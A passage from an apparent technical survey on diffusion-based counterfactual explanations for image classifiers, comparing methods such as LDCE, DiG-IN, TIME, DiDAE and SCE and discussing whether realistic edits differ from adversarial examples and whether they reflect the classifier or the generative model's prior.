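The filter keeps the classifier's gradient only where it agrees with the diffusion model's gradient for the class, which is a problem when the classifier relies on a feature that the diffusion model doesn't associate with that class. For example, a picture agency's watermark misleads ImageNet classifiers into predicting "Granny Smith". Stable Diffusion may have learned what the apple looks like without linking it to the watermark. The two gradients would then agree only by chance in the cells where a watermark could appear, and LDCE would delete most of the classifier's gradient there. The remaining gradient would push the image toward greener skin or a rounder shape. If that changed the prediction, the viewer would see a convincing apple but learn nothing about the classifier's reliance on the watermark.

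A filter of this kind is least reliable when the classifier uses an unexpected cue, which is also when an explanation is most needed, because other models are unlikely to share that cue. LDCE can reveal a misleading cue if the diffusion model shares it. For example, when LDCE edits young faces towards "old", it sometimes adds glasses, which Stable Diffusion may well associate with age too. The filter was also very permissive in the 2024 face experiments, where the 90-degree threshold would let through half of all unrelated gradients.

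Schrodi and colleagues concede that the filter can suppress the explained classifier's signal, but argue that it adds no features of its own, unlike DVCE's robust helper, and that the classifier is still the main cause of the changes. They show edits made with and without the filter and say that it has only a small effect on their content. Individual edits may look alike with and without the filter, but the large changes in FID and flip rate make it hard to accept that its effect is small in general.

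They also tested which parts of an edit the classifier responds to by restoring the original image in one 64-by-64-pixel region at a time and measuring how much the target class's probability changed. In both published examples, a kite (the bird) edited towards "rooster" and a poodle edited towards "dalmatian", the regions that mattered most were those with visible changes. This is evidence against the classifier responding to a faint pattern spread over the whole image. It doesn't rule out a pattern in the same region as the visible change, because each region covers a sixteenth of the picture. It also doesn't answer the objection about suppressed cues, because no test on the edited image can show that the filter has removed a cue.

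They also suggest making several edits with different starting noise, because one edit may show a feature that the filter suppressed in another. Their examples do vary between random seeds, but if the diffusion model doesn't associate a cue with the class, new noise won't change that. Comparing many edits with and without the filter would be more informative, since a feature that keeps appearing only without it may be one that the classifier uses and the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class.

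### Changing the generator's inputs

LDCE alters each denoising step, whereas *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) leaves the denoising rule unchanged and optimises the generator's inputs. With a deterministic sampler, Stable Diffusion's output depends only on the starting noise $z_T$ and the numerical encodings of the text. DiG-IN generates a complete image, passes it to the classifier, and backpropagates through all the denoising steps to adjust these inputs. It therefore needs the classifier's gradients, but it never runs the classifier on a partly denoised image. To save memory, it recomputes intermediate results during backpropagation instead of storing them.

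For a counterfactual of an image $\hat x$, the objective is

$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)}\ \log p_f(y\mid x)-d(x,\hat x),\qquad x=\mathcal D\bigl(z_0(z_T,(C_t),(\varnothing_t))\bigr)$$

Here $C_t$ is the encoded prompt at step $t$ and $\varnothing_t$ is the encoded empty prompt, which the sampler needs for classifier-free guidance. Both can take a different value at each of the 20 steps, and they need not correspond to any real words. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 each encoding has 77 by 768 entries, so the search can adjust about 2.4 million numbers, three times the number of pixel values in the 512-by-512 image. Because the search space is so large, the protection against an attack has to come from the images that the generator tends to produce.

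Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles an adversarial attack, but report that the diffusion model generally leads to meaningful changes. They also average the loss over 16 random crops of each image, with a little noise added to each crop. Similar averaging had not improved DVCE. In the published example, a photograph of a house finch, averaging concentrates the gradient on the bird.

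The text prompt strongly influences the result before the optimisation begins. DiG-IN uses a captioning model to describe the photograph and finds generator inputs that reproduce it. It then replaces the original class name in the caption with the target class, while reusing the original's attention maps to preserve the layout. For one dog, changing "Walker Hound" to "Redbone" left the classifier's confidence in "Redbone" at 0.00, and the optimisation raised it to 0.99. For a polar bear, the new text alone gave "brown bear" a confidence of 0.76, and the optimisation raised it only to 0.92. Most of the polar bear edit could have come from any competent image editor. When Stable Diffusion can't correctly depict the named class, the starting image can be useless. For "Clumber", a breed of spaniel, it generated a person, and the optimisation failed to turn the person into a dog.

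The choice of classifier can still affect the edit. Augustin and colleagues edited an image of a custard apple towards "jackfruit", using each of four classifiers in turn as the guide. All four classified the edit guided by a ViT-B as jackfruit, with confidences from 0.72 to 0.99. The edit guided by an EVA02 network received a jackfruit confidence of 0.81 from that network but at most 0.28 from the others. These numbers don't show whether the EVA02 edit contains a feature peculiar to that network or a pattern that merely fools it.

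Participants in a 30-person user study found 76.0 per cent of DiG-IN's edits realistic, compared with 40.4 per cent of DVCE's. They preferred DiG-IN in 59.5 per cent of comparisons and DVCE in 18.1 per cent. Augustin and colleagues had excluded pairs in which either method failed to reach a confidence of 0.8. The questions were also about how the pictures looked, so the study didn't measure which method explains the classifier better.

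DiG-IN's distance term penalises changes outside the object, so its counterfactuals do not reveal background features that the classifier uses. The same framework can also hold the object fixed and change the activation of a single neuron. For one neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", lowering the activation removed the sand around the crab. In one photograph, the crab remained but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 0.93 to 0.04.

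### Images on which two classifiers disagree

DiG-IN can also compare two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, without starting from a photograph. It begins with an image generated from the class name and looks for one that $f$ assigns to the class and $g$ doesn't:

$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)}\ p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)$$

An ordinary zebra would score badly here because both classifiers would recognise it. The objective therefore favours features that separate the classifiers, so the generator's bias towards typical images of the class is less of a problem.

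Augustin and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, used as a zero-shot classifier that chooses the class whose name best matches the image. Their search found waffles that CLIP classified as "waffle iron", stone bridges that it classified as "steel arch bridge", and spoons on wooden tables that it classified as "wooden spoon". CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name without combining them correctly. They found the same errors after replacing the ImageNet classifier with a vision transformer.

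A generated image could still contain a pattern that fools only CLIP. Augustin and colleagues therefore searched a large collection of web images for real pictures of the same things, and found similar errors. CLIP classified both published photographs of waffles as "waffle iron" with a confidence of 1.00. The evidence is weaker for the class "space bar", for which DiG-IN had drawn those words over a starry background. Few real images matched this, and the two published ones received confidences of 0.81 and 0.40, compared with 1.00 and 0.99 for the generated images.

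### Methods that need only outputs

Many commercial classifiers return a label or a score but no gradients. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2024) describes TIME, a method that needs only images and the labels the classifier gives them. TIME adds new text tokens to Stable Diffusion, one for the general appearance of the images and one for each class, trained on the images that the classifier assigned to that class. To edit an image, TIME finds the noise that reproduces it with the token for its predicted class, then generates a new image from that noise with the target class's token.

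TIME uses the classifier only to sort the images by label. It doesn't use the classifier's gradients to make the edit, so it can't fit a pattern to the classifier's weights. But TIME also can't distinguish classifiers that sort the images identically. For example, if all the images lie on the line $x_2=0$, then $f=x_1$ and $f=x_1+10x_2$ give them the same labels, so they would produce the same tokens and the same edits. A token can also pick up any difference between the two sets of images. If most of the images labelled "smiling" show women wearing lipstick, the token for "smiling" may add lipstick even if the classifier ignores it.

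DiffEx (2025) uses a vision-language model to propose a hierarchy of named features, such as "beard" and, beneath it, "goatee". A text-to-image model makes the corresponding edits, and the classifier's scores show which features matter to it. The viewer knows what each edit is meant to change, and the edits don't use the classifier's gradient. However, the search can only find features in the hierarchy, and an edit meant to add a beard may also change other things that the text-to-image model associates with beards.

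### Editing an embedding instead of an image

Bender and Morik's DiDAE (*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, 2026) also avoids gradients through the classifier, but its pretrained part is an image encoder such as CLIP, which turns an image into a vector $z$. Bender and Morik train their own diffusion model to turn such vectors back into images instead of using a ready-made text-to-image model. DiDAE therefore gives up the main advantage of LDCE-txt and DiG-IN in return for speed.

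A fixed set of directions $v_k$ describes how the vector can change. The directions can come from labelled attributes or from a statistical decomposition of the vectors. DiDAE approximates the explained classifier with a linear score $w^\top z$, fitted to its outputs, and moves along one direction until this score changes sign:

$$z'=z-\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad w^\top z'=-w^\top z$$

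The diffusion model then decodes $z'$, starting from the noise that reproduces the original image. Each direction gives a separate counterfactual. With $w=(1,10)$ and $z=(-2,0)$, moving along the first coordinate gives $(2,0)$ and moving along the second gives $(-2,0.4)$. The viewer would see the robust change and the fragile one as separate edits if the decoder made both visible.

The formula can also flip the linear score along a direction that hardly affects it. If $w^\top v_k$ were 0.01 in this example, the vector would have to move 400 units, probably far from the vector of any real image. Bender and Morik note that some edits leave the region where their decoder works well. Even a moderate edit is guaranteed to change only the linear approximation's output. The classifier being explained still has to be run on the decoded image, because both the approximation and the decoding can introduce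 errors.

Bender and Morik tested DiDAE on a blond-hair classifier trained on data in which hair colour was strongly linked to gender. They counted an edit as successful only if it changed the predictions of both the classifier and a separately trained copy. For a ResNet-18, DiDAE succeeded on 42.0 per cent of the images, compared with 26.5 per cent for ACE, 20.0 for DiME and 12.0 for FastDiME. For a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors, where DiDAE needs no approximation, it succeeded on 49.0 per cent, while none of the other three methods exceeded 11.5. DiDAE produced about 12 edits per second on one A100 graphics card, compared with roughly one every 100 seconds for ACE.

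SCE, the earlier method by Bender, Herrmann and colleagues that filters the classifier's gradients through a diffusion model, did best on the ResNet-18, at 92.0 per cent. Bender and Morik say that SCE "slightly outperforms" DiDAE, but on this measure it succeeded more than twice as often. Avoiding gradients made the edits much faster, but SCE was better at changing both classifiers' answers. SCE can't be used for the linear classifier on CLIP's vectors, because it needs to train a copy of the network from random weights.

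## Does staying on the data manifold rule out an adversarial example?

Nearly all of these methods use a generative model to keep edits close to real images. The common argument that this alone separates them from attacks rests on two premises that are only partly true: that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and that a diffusion model returns images to it.

### Why attacks tend to leave the data

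Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, build the first premise into their definitions. They call an edited image $\hat x$ a counterfactual explanation of $x^*$ if it is close to $x^*$, if the classifier gives the target class the highest probability, and if the image is likely enough under the true data distribution:

$$d(\hat x,x^*)\le\delta,\qquad p_{\text{data}}(\hat x)\ge\epsilon$$

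An adversarial example meets the same conditions on closeness and class as a counterfactual but has $p_{\text{data}}(\hat x)\le\epsilon$. Vaeth and colleagues call the density criterion fidelity and point out that the two definitions differ only in this respect. Neither definition mentions the true label.

The idea that adversarial examples are unlikely images dates back to the first research on them. Freiesleben traces it to Szegedy and colleagues, and describes a later version by Tanay and Griffin, in which adversarial examples lie slightly outside the data, near a tilted decision boundary. For example, the decision boundary of the linear classifier $f=x_1+10x_2$ meets the data line $x_2=0$ at an angle of less than 6 degrees.

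Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models*, support the premise with a theory. They use a normalising flow, an invertible network $g$ that turns a code $z$ with a simple Gaussian distribution into an image $x=g(z)$. Their method encodes the original image, follows the classifier's gradient in the code, and decodes the result. To first order, a step of size $\lambda$ changes the image by

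$$\Delta x=\lambda\,JJ^\top\,\nabla f_t(x),\qquad J=\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}$$

where $f_t$ is the probability of the target class. A plain attack follows $\nabla f_t$ without the factor $JJ^\top$. If the data hardly vary in some direction, a well-trained flow hardly moves the image in that direction, so $JJ^\top$ shrinks the gradient there. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the factor across the manifold goes to zero as the data become infinitely thin.

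Suppose the data have a spread of 1 along $x_1$ and a small spread $s$ along $x_2$. An ideal flow is then $g(z)=(z_1,\,s z_2)$, and it turns the classifier's gradient $(1,10)$ into $(1,\,10s^2)$. With $s=0.01$ this is $(1,\,0.001)$, so the component along the fragile direction $x_2$ almost vanishes.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested the method on data on a three-dimensional helix. Across 1,000 searches, the ordinary gradient led to points at a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, compared with 0.01 for the gradient with respect to the latent code. *xGEMs* (2018) shows the same contrast with data on a parabola.

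Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) most directly measured whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold, in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They generated images of the letters A to J by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating characters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. The point on the manifold nearest to an attacked image was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They consider this intuitive, because leaving the manifold should be the easiest way to fool a well-trained classifier.

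### Errors among realistic images

An attack may take the easiest way without needing it. Stutz and colleagues therefore forced the attack to stay on the manifold by searching over the code of a generative model:

$$\max_{\zeta}\ L\bigl(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\bigr)\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\le 0.3$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decoder, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the classifier's loss. The result is called an on-manifold adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong although $y$ is still the most probable true label. Such images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, but some were found among the letters, handwritten characters, clothing and faces. A person can often name the change, such as a missing tail on a handwritten 8 or a missing collar on a pullover.

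As the classifiers received more training images, both their test error and the success rate of these attacks fell. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning realistic images that the classifier gets wrong. The evidence is clearest for the letters. For the other images, they had to learn an approximate manifold, and most of their adversarial faces were not very realistic.

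This attack is almost the same as the counterfactual search of Dombrowski and colleagues, since both follow the classifier's gradient through a decoder. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes such a search for generative models in general and calls the results "counterfactual attacks". The important difference is what the decoder has learned. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each class, so that changing the code of a 5 would not turn it into a real 6. A generative model trained on all classes allows the search to cross into the target class but doesn't guarantee that it will.

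In the linear example the search can stop short. Let the spread along $x_2$ be $s=0.1$ and the correct class be the sign of $x_1$. Starting from $(-2,0)$, Dombrowski and colleagues' search moves in the direction $(1,0.1)$ and reaches the decision boundary at

$$(-1,\ 0.1)$$

Just beyond this point the classifier predicts "positive", but $x_1$ is still clearly negative. The point is also more probable than the original, because it lies nearer the centre of the data. An ideal generative model has led to an adversarial example with excellent fidelity. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit as thickness goes to zero. With $s=0.01$, the same search reaches the boundary at about $(-0.02,\,0.002)$, where $x_1$ has almost changed sign. The classifier's error rate on the data also falls from 25 per cent to about 3 per cent, which fits Stutz and colleagues' account.

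A classifier with a very low error rate may still have adversarial examples on the data manifold. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network classified 20 million new ones without an error. They then searched along the inner sphere, where the true class can't change, and found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

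The nearest point on the outer sphere is 0.3 away. If a counterfactual search required both realism and closeness, staying exactly on the data manifold and returning the nearest point with a different prediction, it would therefore usually return an adversarial example (a misclassified point on the same sphere) rather than a member of the other class.

Gilmer and colleagues trace this to geometry. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to its nearest error on that sphere is at most of the order of

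$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $p=0.99$ and $n=500$ this is about 0.10. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator. Even if all the errors form a single cap around one pole, a cap that covers 1 per cent of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, and so comes close to most points.

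Photographs may be less extreme than the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues' attack found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 per cent of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59, whereas an ordinary network's errors were only 1.3 away. Geometry alone therefore doesn't force errors to lie close to most digits.

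*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) gives further evidence for the first premise. Its images are artificial squiggles generated by a known process, so the true label can be recalculated after every change. Attacks confined to the manifold had only limited success, and larger changes sometimes made an image easier to classify. The frequency of on-manifold adversarial examples evidently depends on the data and the classifier.

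Such examples also occur outside toy data. DiG-IN, for example, generated realistic images of waffles that CLIP classified as "waffle iron". Dombrowski and colleagues also cite Song and colleagues, who used a GAN to generate adversarial images and checked them with human observers. Neither result started from a given photograph, so these images are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense of a small change to an original, but they show that a realistic generated image can still get the wrong label.

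### A density is not a boundary

A diffusion model learns a density, which makes some images more likely than others but does not divide them into those on the manifold and those off it. The second premise, that the model allows only images on the manifold, therefore needs a threshold $\epsilon$, which someone has to choose. Vaeth and colleagues also have to replace the unknown density $p_{\text{data}}$ with a learned one, and they estimate an image's likelihood from a bound because the learned density is intractable too.

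They tested this measure on edits meant to add eyeglasses to CelebA faces and to remove soccer balls from the artificial images in SportBalls. The table gives average scores in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. The last column gives scores for images generated without the closeness term.

| Images | Original | Counterfactual | Adversarial example | Without closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
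| SportBalls | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| CelebA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

On faces, the score separates counterfactuals from attacks well. On SportBalls, the two averages are almost equal, and the counterfactuals' standard deviation of 0.4 is much larger than the gap between them. The images in the last column show no soccer balls, and Vaeth and colleagues describe them as high-fidelity, yet they score worse than the attacks, so a threshold that rejects the average attack would also reject the average image in that column. The exact figures matter less than the overlap because the test used only four starting images from each dataset.

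Vaeth and colleagues don't enforce a threshold while generating an edit. They rely on the diffusion model to sample likely images, but guidance changes which images it samples. Guidance of strength $s$ aims roughly at images in proportion to

$$p_{\text{gen}}(x)\;p_{\text{cl}}(y_t\mid x)^{s}$$

where $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the learned density. If the classifier is very confident about an unlikely image, the second factor can outweigh the first. Vaeth and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no mathematical guarantees.

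The theorems of Dombrowski and colleagues cover flows and, under stronger assumptions, autoencoders and GANs, but not diffusion models. Even a good autoencoder may not keep counterfactuals on the data manifold in practice. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) argues that standard decoders don't preserve the shape of the data, so a path through the latent space can leave the manifold. It proposes measuring distances there with a geometry derived from a decoder that also estimates its own uncertainty.

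Methods that add only a little noise also filter out perturbations in fragile directions poorly, because the denoiser removes less of them at low noise levels. In the thin Gaussian cloud, which has a spread of 0.1 along $x_2$, the denoiser leaves half of a perturbation in that direction when the noise level is 0.1, and 92 per cent when it is 0.03. Lee and Kim's attacks on diffusion-based defences exploited the same weakness in real networks.

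### Classifiers that no realistic edit can tell apart

Suppose a generative model kept every edit exactly on the manifold. As the linear example showed, edits kept on the data line $x_2=0$ are the same for the fragile classifier $x_1+10x_2$ and the sound classifier $x_1$. With $g(z)=(z,0)$, the score $f(g(z))$ equals $z$ for both, so searches over the code $z$ agree at every step, not only in their final edits. The same is true of $x_1+1000x_2$, although a change of 0.002 is enough to flip that classifier at $(-2,0)$.

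Adding any function that is zero on the data manifold to any classifier's score leaves the score unchanged on the manifold, but can make the classifier arbitrarily fragile off it. No edit confined to the manifold would reveal this fragility. A better generative model keeps edits closer to the manifold, so its counterfactuals reveal even less of it.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should reveal this fragility. Dombrowski and colleagues hold that a counterfactual has to be realistic so that it shows how the network behaves on the data. The network trains only on the manifold, so training doesn't determine its gradient in directions off the manifold. The weight of 10 in the linear example may be left over from random initialisation, and it doesn't affect how the classifier separates images that actually occur. An explanation that reflected this weight would also be easy to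 manipulate, because a developer could set the weight to any value and change the explanation without changing any prediction on the data.

Freiesleben, by contrast, notes that adversarial examples show where a model fails, and that examining these failures helps us understand it better. The failures also matter without an attacker, because the images a classifier receives in use may differ from its training images. A hospital that is about to replace its scanners, for example, needs to know whether its classifier is fragile. Suppose the new scanners add 0.3 to $x_2$ in every image. The fragile classifier's score rises by 3, so it now wrongly labels every input with $x_1$ between $-3$ and 0 as positive, while the sound classifier is unaffected.

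For pictures from the new camera, the fragile weight is the reason for the wrong label. The classifier labels the input $(-2,\,0.3)$ "positive" only because of $x_2$. A method confined to the line would first have to replace this input with a point on the line, most naturally $(-2,0)$, which the classifier labels "negative". The label would therefore change before the search for a counterfactual began, and the explanation would omit $x_2$, the cause of the error.

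The first position is convincing for questions about images like those in the training data, but it fails when the input comes from elsewhere. A realistic edit is best read as evidence of how the classifier behaves on realistic images. Anyone who also wants to know whether the classifier is robust has to test that separately.

### The label after the edit

An edit must be realistic to be readable, but realism doesn't determine whether the edited image is adversarial. The pullover without a collar is readable, and if it is also likely enough under the data distribution, it is a counterfactual explanation by Vaeth and colleagues' definition. It is an adversarial example by Stutz and colleagues' definition, because it is still a pullover and the classifier mislabels it. It also usefully shows the viewer that removing the collar can change the classifier's output.

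If the edit had instead turned the pullover into a convincing coat, and the classifier had labelled it "coat", the image could have had the same fidelity without being adversarial. The two cases differ only in the true label after the edit. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model's density can supply that label. For artificial letters and squiggles, the process that generated them determines it, but for photographs a person has to judge it.

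## Does the edit show the classifier's reasons or the diffusion model's prior?

An edit can be realistic and change the true label but still mislead a viewer about the classifier. Suppose the woman in the portrait now smiles, wears lipstick and has a slightly different fringe, and the classifier labels her "smiling". The classifier's gradient may have raised the corners of her mouth. The diffusion model may have added the lipstick because smiling women in its training photographs often wear it. The fringe may have changed only because the noise erased the original hair and the model regenerated it. The finished picture doesn't show which changes came from the classifier's gradient and which came from the diffusion model.

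### Two features that occur together

Take two Gaussian features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The classifier predicts "positive" when $x_1>0$ and ignores $x_2$. The most likely value of $x_2$ for a given $x_1$ is $0.8x_1$. If we start at such a point and move $x_1$ by 2, the most plausible edit is

$$(-1,\,-0.8)\;\rightarrow\;(1,\ 0.8)$$

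The second feature has moved by 1.6, so a viewer would wrongly infer that it matters to the classifier. An edit that changed $x_1$ alone would end at $(1,-0.8)$, which is about 35 times less likely under the data distribution.

Guidance through a denoiser has the same effect. An ideal denoiser multiplies the classifier's gradient, here $(1,0)$, by $\Sigma(\Sigma+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data and $\sigma$ is the noise level. With $\sigma=1$ the result is about $(0.40,\,0.24)$, which moves $x_2$ by 0.59 for every unit of $x_1$. This ratio is 0.78 at $\sigma=3.4$, where DVCE starts, and 0.02 at $\sigma=0.1$. High noise protects best against fragile directions, but it also changes correlated features the most.

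Very different classifiers can therefore produce similar edits. A classifier that reads only $x_2$ has a gradient perpendicular to the first classifier's, but its most plausible edit, from $(-0.8,-1)$ to $(0.8,1)$, is only 13 degrees from the first classifier's edit in direction.

The extra change is a fault if an engineer wants to know which features the classifier uses, because then only $x_1$ should change. It is useful if a doctor wants to know what a scan would look like if a disease had progressed, because the doctor wants to see everything that would change with the disease, whether or not the classifier uses it.

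A correlation may not be enough even for the doctor's question. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) argues that explanations should follow a causal model of the data, because observations alone don't reveal how changing one factor would affect the others. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, raising $x_1$ by 2 raises $x_2$ by 1.6. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, or a third factor causes both, changing $x_1$ directly doesn't change $x_2$. An ordinary diffusion model learns only the joint distribution, which can be the same in all three cases.

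### Removing or randomising the classifier

The simplest test is to run the diffusion model on the same image with the same noise but without the classifier. Any change that still appears did not need the classifier. In Jeanneret and colleagues' unguided run, only 8.6 per cent of the faces changed class, so redrawing alone rarely flips the prediction on this task. But the flip rate doesn't count visible changes that have no effect on the classifier.

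A text-to-image model can contribute much more to an edit without the classifier, as it did through the new caption in DiG-IN's polar bear example. Schrodi and colleagues made DVCE edits without the classifier being explained, but these don't show the effect of the prior alone because the robust helper classifier still guided them.

Some methods try to prevent redrawing instead of measuring it. FiRe, by Zeng and colleagues, samples its noise once. After every update, it resets the noisy image outside the mask to its initial state, and it also blends the clean image with the original there. A fringe outside the mask stays the same, but the model can still redraw details inside the mask.

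Another test keeps the whole procedure but gives the classifier random weights, so its gradient contains nothing learned about the classes. Väth and colleagues ran this test with an AlexNet, a small convolutional network, in a study of DVCE-style guidance. They edited 50 ImageNet photographs from each of six classes towards a related class, for example from cheetah to leopard. They then checked whether other networks classified the edited images as the target class. The table compares the random network with a trained ConvNeXt, with and without the robust helper classifier. The figures without the helper are the figures with it minus the published changes.

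| Network that judges the edits | Random weights, with helper (%) | Random weights, no helper (%) | ConvNeXt, with helper (%) | ConvNeXt, no helper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained AlexNet | 23 | 4 | 36 | 6 |
| Noise-trained U-Net | 22 | 1 | 40 | 5 |
| Swin transformer | 14 | 0 | 54 | 20 |
| The robust helper itself | 21 | 1 | 28 | 1 |

With random weights and the helper, other networks classified between 14 and 23 per cent of the edits as the target class, while the random network classified none of them that way. Väth and colleagues had expected no meaningful changes and attribute the ones they found to the helper. The near-zero figures without the helper fit that explanation. The diffusion model had learned from unlabelled images and seldom produced the target class by itself.

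The last column shows weaker results for ConvNeXt, whose guidance without the helper produced target-class features that AlexNet and the U-Net recognised only slightly more often than with random weights. The Swin transformer recognised them in 20 per cent of the edits, perhaps because it shares some features with ConvNeXt that the other judges lack.

The same study gives a rough idea of how much of an edit is unrelated to the classifier's training. Without the helper, the average perceptual distance from the original was about 0.22 for the random network and 0.25 for ConvNeXt, so most of the measured change would have occurred with meaningless guidance. We can't attribute all of that change to redrawing, because a random gradient also changes the image and perceptual distances don't simply add up.

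Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every edit that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the target class. This would remove all the edits made for the random network. But for a trained classifier, it would keep an edit whose visible features came from the helper or the prior, as long as the classifier responded to some part of it. Their experiment also doesn't show how methods such as ACE and LDCE would behave when the classifier has random weights.

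### Swapping the classifier

One way to compare two trained classifiers is to edit the same image with the same noise for each. Any differences between the edits must then come from the classifiers, at least indirectly. Augustin and colleagues ran a test of this kind with their church edits, in which the towers varied with the classifier.

Even meaningless guidance might have changed the towers, though. A network with random weights, run with the same seed, would show how much variation such guidance causes. Väth and colleagues had such a network and six trained ones, but they don't report using the same noise for all seven. They also left reruns with different seeds to future work because of the computing time, so their results don't separate the effect of the classifier from the effect of the noise.

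Swapping classifiers is more informative when the difference between them is known. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021), which introduced DiVE, compares a smile classifier that has a gender bias with one that doesn't. If a classifier confuses smiling with gender, edits towards "smiling" should change gender too. The paper measures how closely smiling and gender go together in the edits and compares this with the classifier's actual bias. DiVE detected the bias better than an earlier method, PE, even though DiVE's generator had not been trained on the biased data. This makes the generator a less likely source of the extra gender changes. DiVE doesn't use a diffusion model, but the same experiment would work with one.

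The correlated example shows why such a test should compare edits across classifiers. The edit for the classifier that uses $x_1$ also changes $x_2$, so a change in $x_2$ alone is weak evidence that a classifier uses $x_2$. If the edit for another classifier, made with the same generator and starting point, changes $x_2$ more relative to $x_1$, that is evidence that this classifier gives more weight to $x_2$ than the first one does.

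### Planting a cue

Researchers can also train a classifier on images with a misleading cue and check whether the edits reveal it. In the study that introduced SCE, Bender and colleagues built a dataset called Square, in which every image shows a square on a plain background. The images vary only in the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The label depends on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness correlates with it and the background covers more pixels, so the classifier learned to rely on the background.

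Bender and colleagues divided how often successful edits changed the dominant feature by how often that feature dominated the classifier's response. A score near 100 per cent means that the edits show the dominant feature about as often as they should.

| Method | Flip rate on Square (%) | Dominant feature changed, relative to its true rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4 | 36.7 |
| DiME | 31.9 | 0.0 |
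| FastDiME | 24.0 | 7.4 |
| SCE | 100.0 | 103.9 |

DiME and FastDiME almost completely missed a cue that the classifier relied on. The prior is probably not the only reason, since only 28.4 per cent of the DiME edits that flipped the classifier's prediction, and 36.7 per cent of the FastDiME ones, also flipped that of a separately trained copy. Many of the edits may therefore have exploited peculiarities of the original classifier's weights. Whatever the cause, a viewer can't conclude that a classifier ignores a feature just because one method's edits leave it unchanged.

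The sparsity of SCE's edits suggests that its score doesn't come from the diffusion model's prior, though in principle it could. The edits scored 95.4 out of 100 for sparsity, which is high when one of the four known factors changes much more than the others. A diffusion model that had learned the planted correlation would tend to change the background's brightness along with the square's, which would lower the sparsity score.

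A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by tying a cue to the label in the classifier's training images while keeping it independent of the label in the generator's. If the cue then appears in edits for the biased classifier but not in edits for an unbiased one, the generator can't have supplied the association.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports a more direct test. It simulates a misleading correlation, at ten strengths, between the view from which an X-ray was taken and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The generator then changes the view in each image without guidance from the classifier. This changed the effusion prediction in 11 per cent of cases with no planted correlation and in 47 per cent with the strongest. On real images, the ten classifiers' AUC, a standard measure of how well they rank sick patients above healthy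 ones, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

The 11 per cent is a useful baseline. It may arise because the classifier uses the view a little even without a planted correlation, or because the generator slightly alters signs of fluid when it changes the view. The rise to 47 per cent is much harder to attribute to the generator. Weng and colleagues' pacemaker test used the same logic, and both tests are limited to cues that someone already suspects.

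### Undoing the edit piece by piece

If an edit changes several things, a viewer can restore them one at a time and rerun the classifier. In the correlated example, moving $x_2$ back from 0.8 to $-0.8$ leaves the answer positive, while moving $x_1$ back reverses it. The viewer can then identify $x_1$ as the cause without knowing how the diffusion model works.

Restoring one edited part at a time can miss features the classifier uses when any one of them is enough for its prediction. Suppose it predicts "positive" if either of two features is above zero, and the edit raises both above zero. Restoring either one leaves the prediction positive, so neither seems to matter. Adding one change at a time to the original image would reveal both, since each flips the prediction alone, but this test fails if the classifier requires both features. A complete test has to try combinations of changes, which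 is feasible for three or four named changes but not for thousands of pixels.

Most published tests work with regions, like Schrodi and colleagues' test of LDCE, or with pixels, like the COUT score. Neither approach can separate lipstick from a smile, because the two features occupy the same part of the face.

SCE includes something close to a test by restoration. After finding one counterfactual, it locks those changes and searches for another that flips the answer by different means. For a blond-hair classifier, one edit changed the hair colour and another altered features associated with being male or female. Bender and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses gender as a shortcut. Two separate edits are better evidence for this than a single edit that changes hair and gender together, since the diffusion model's prior could have linked the two. It is still necessary to check that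 the second edit left the hair colour unchanged.

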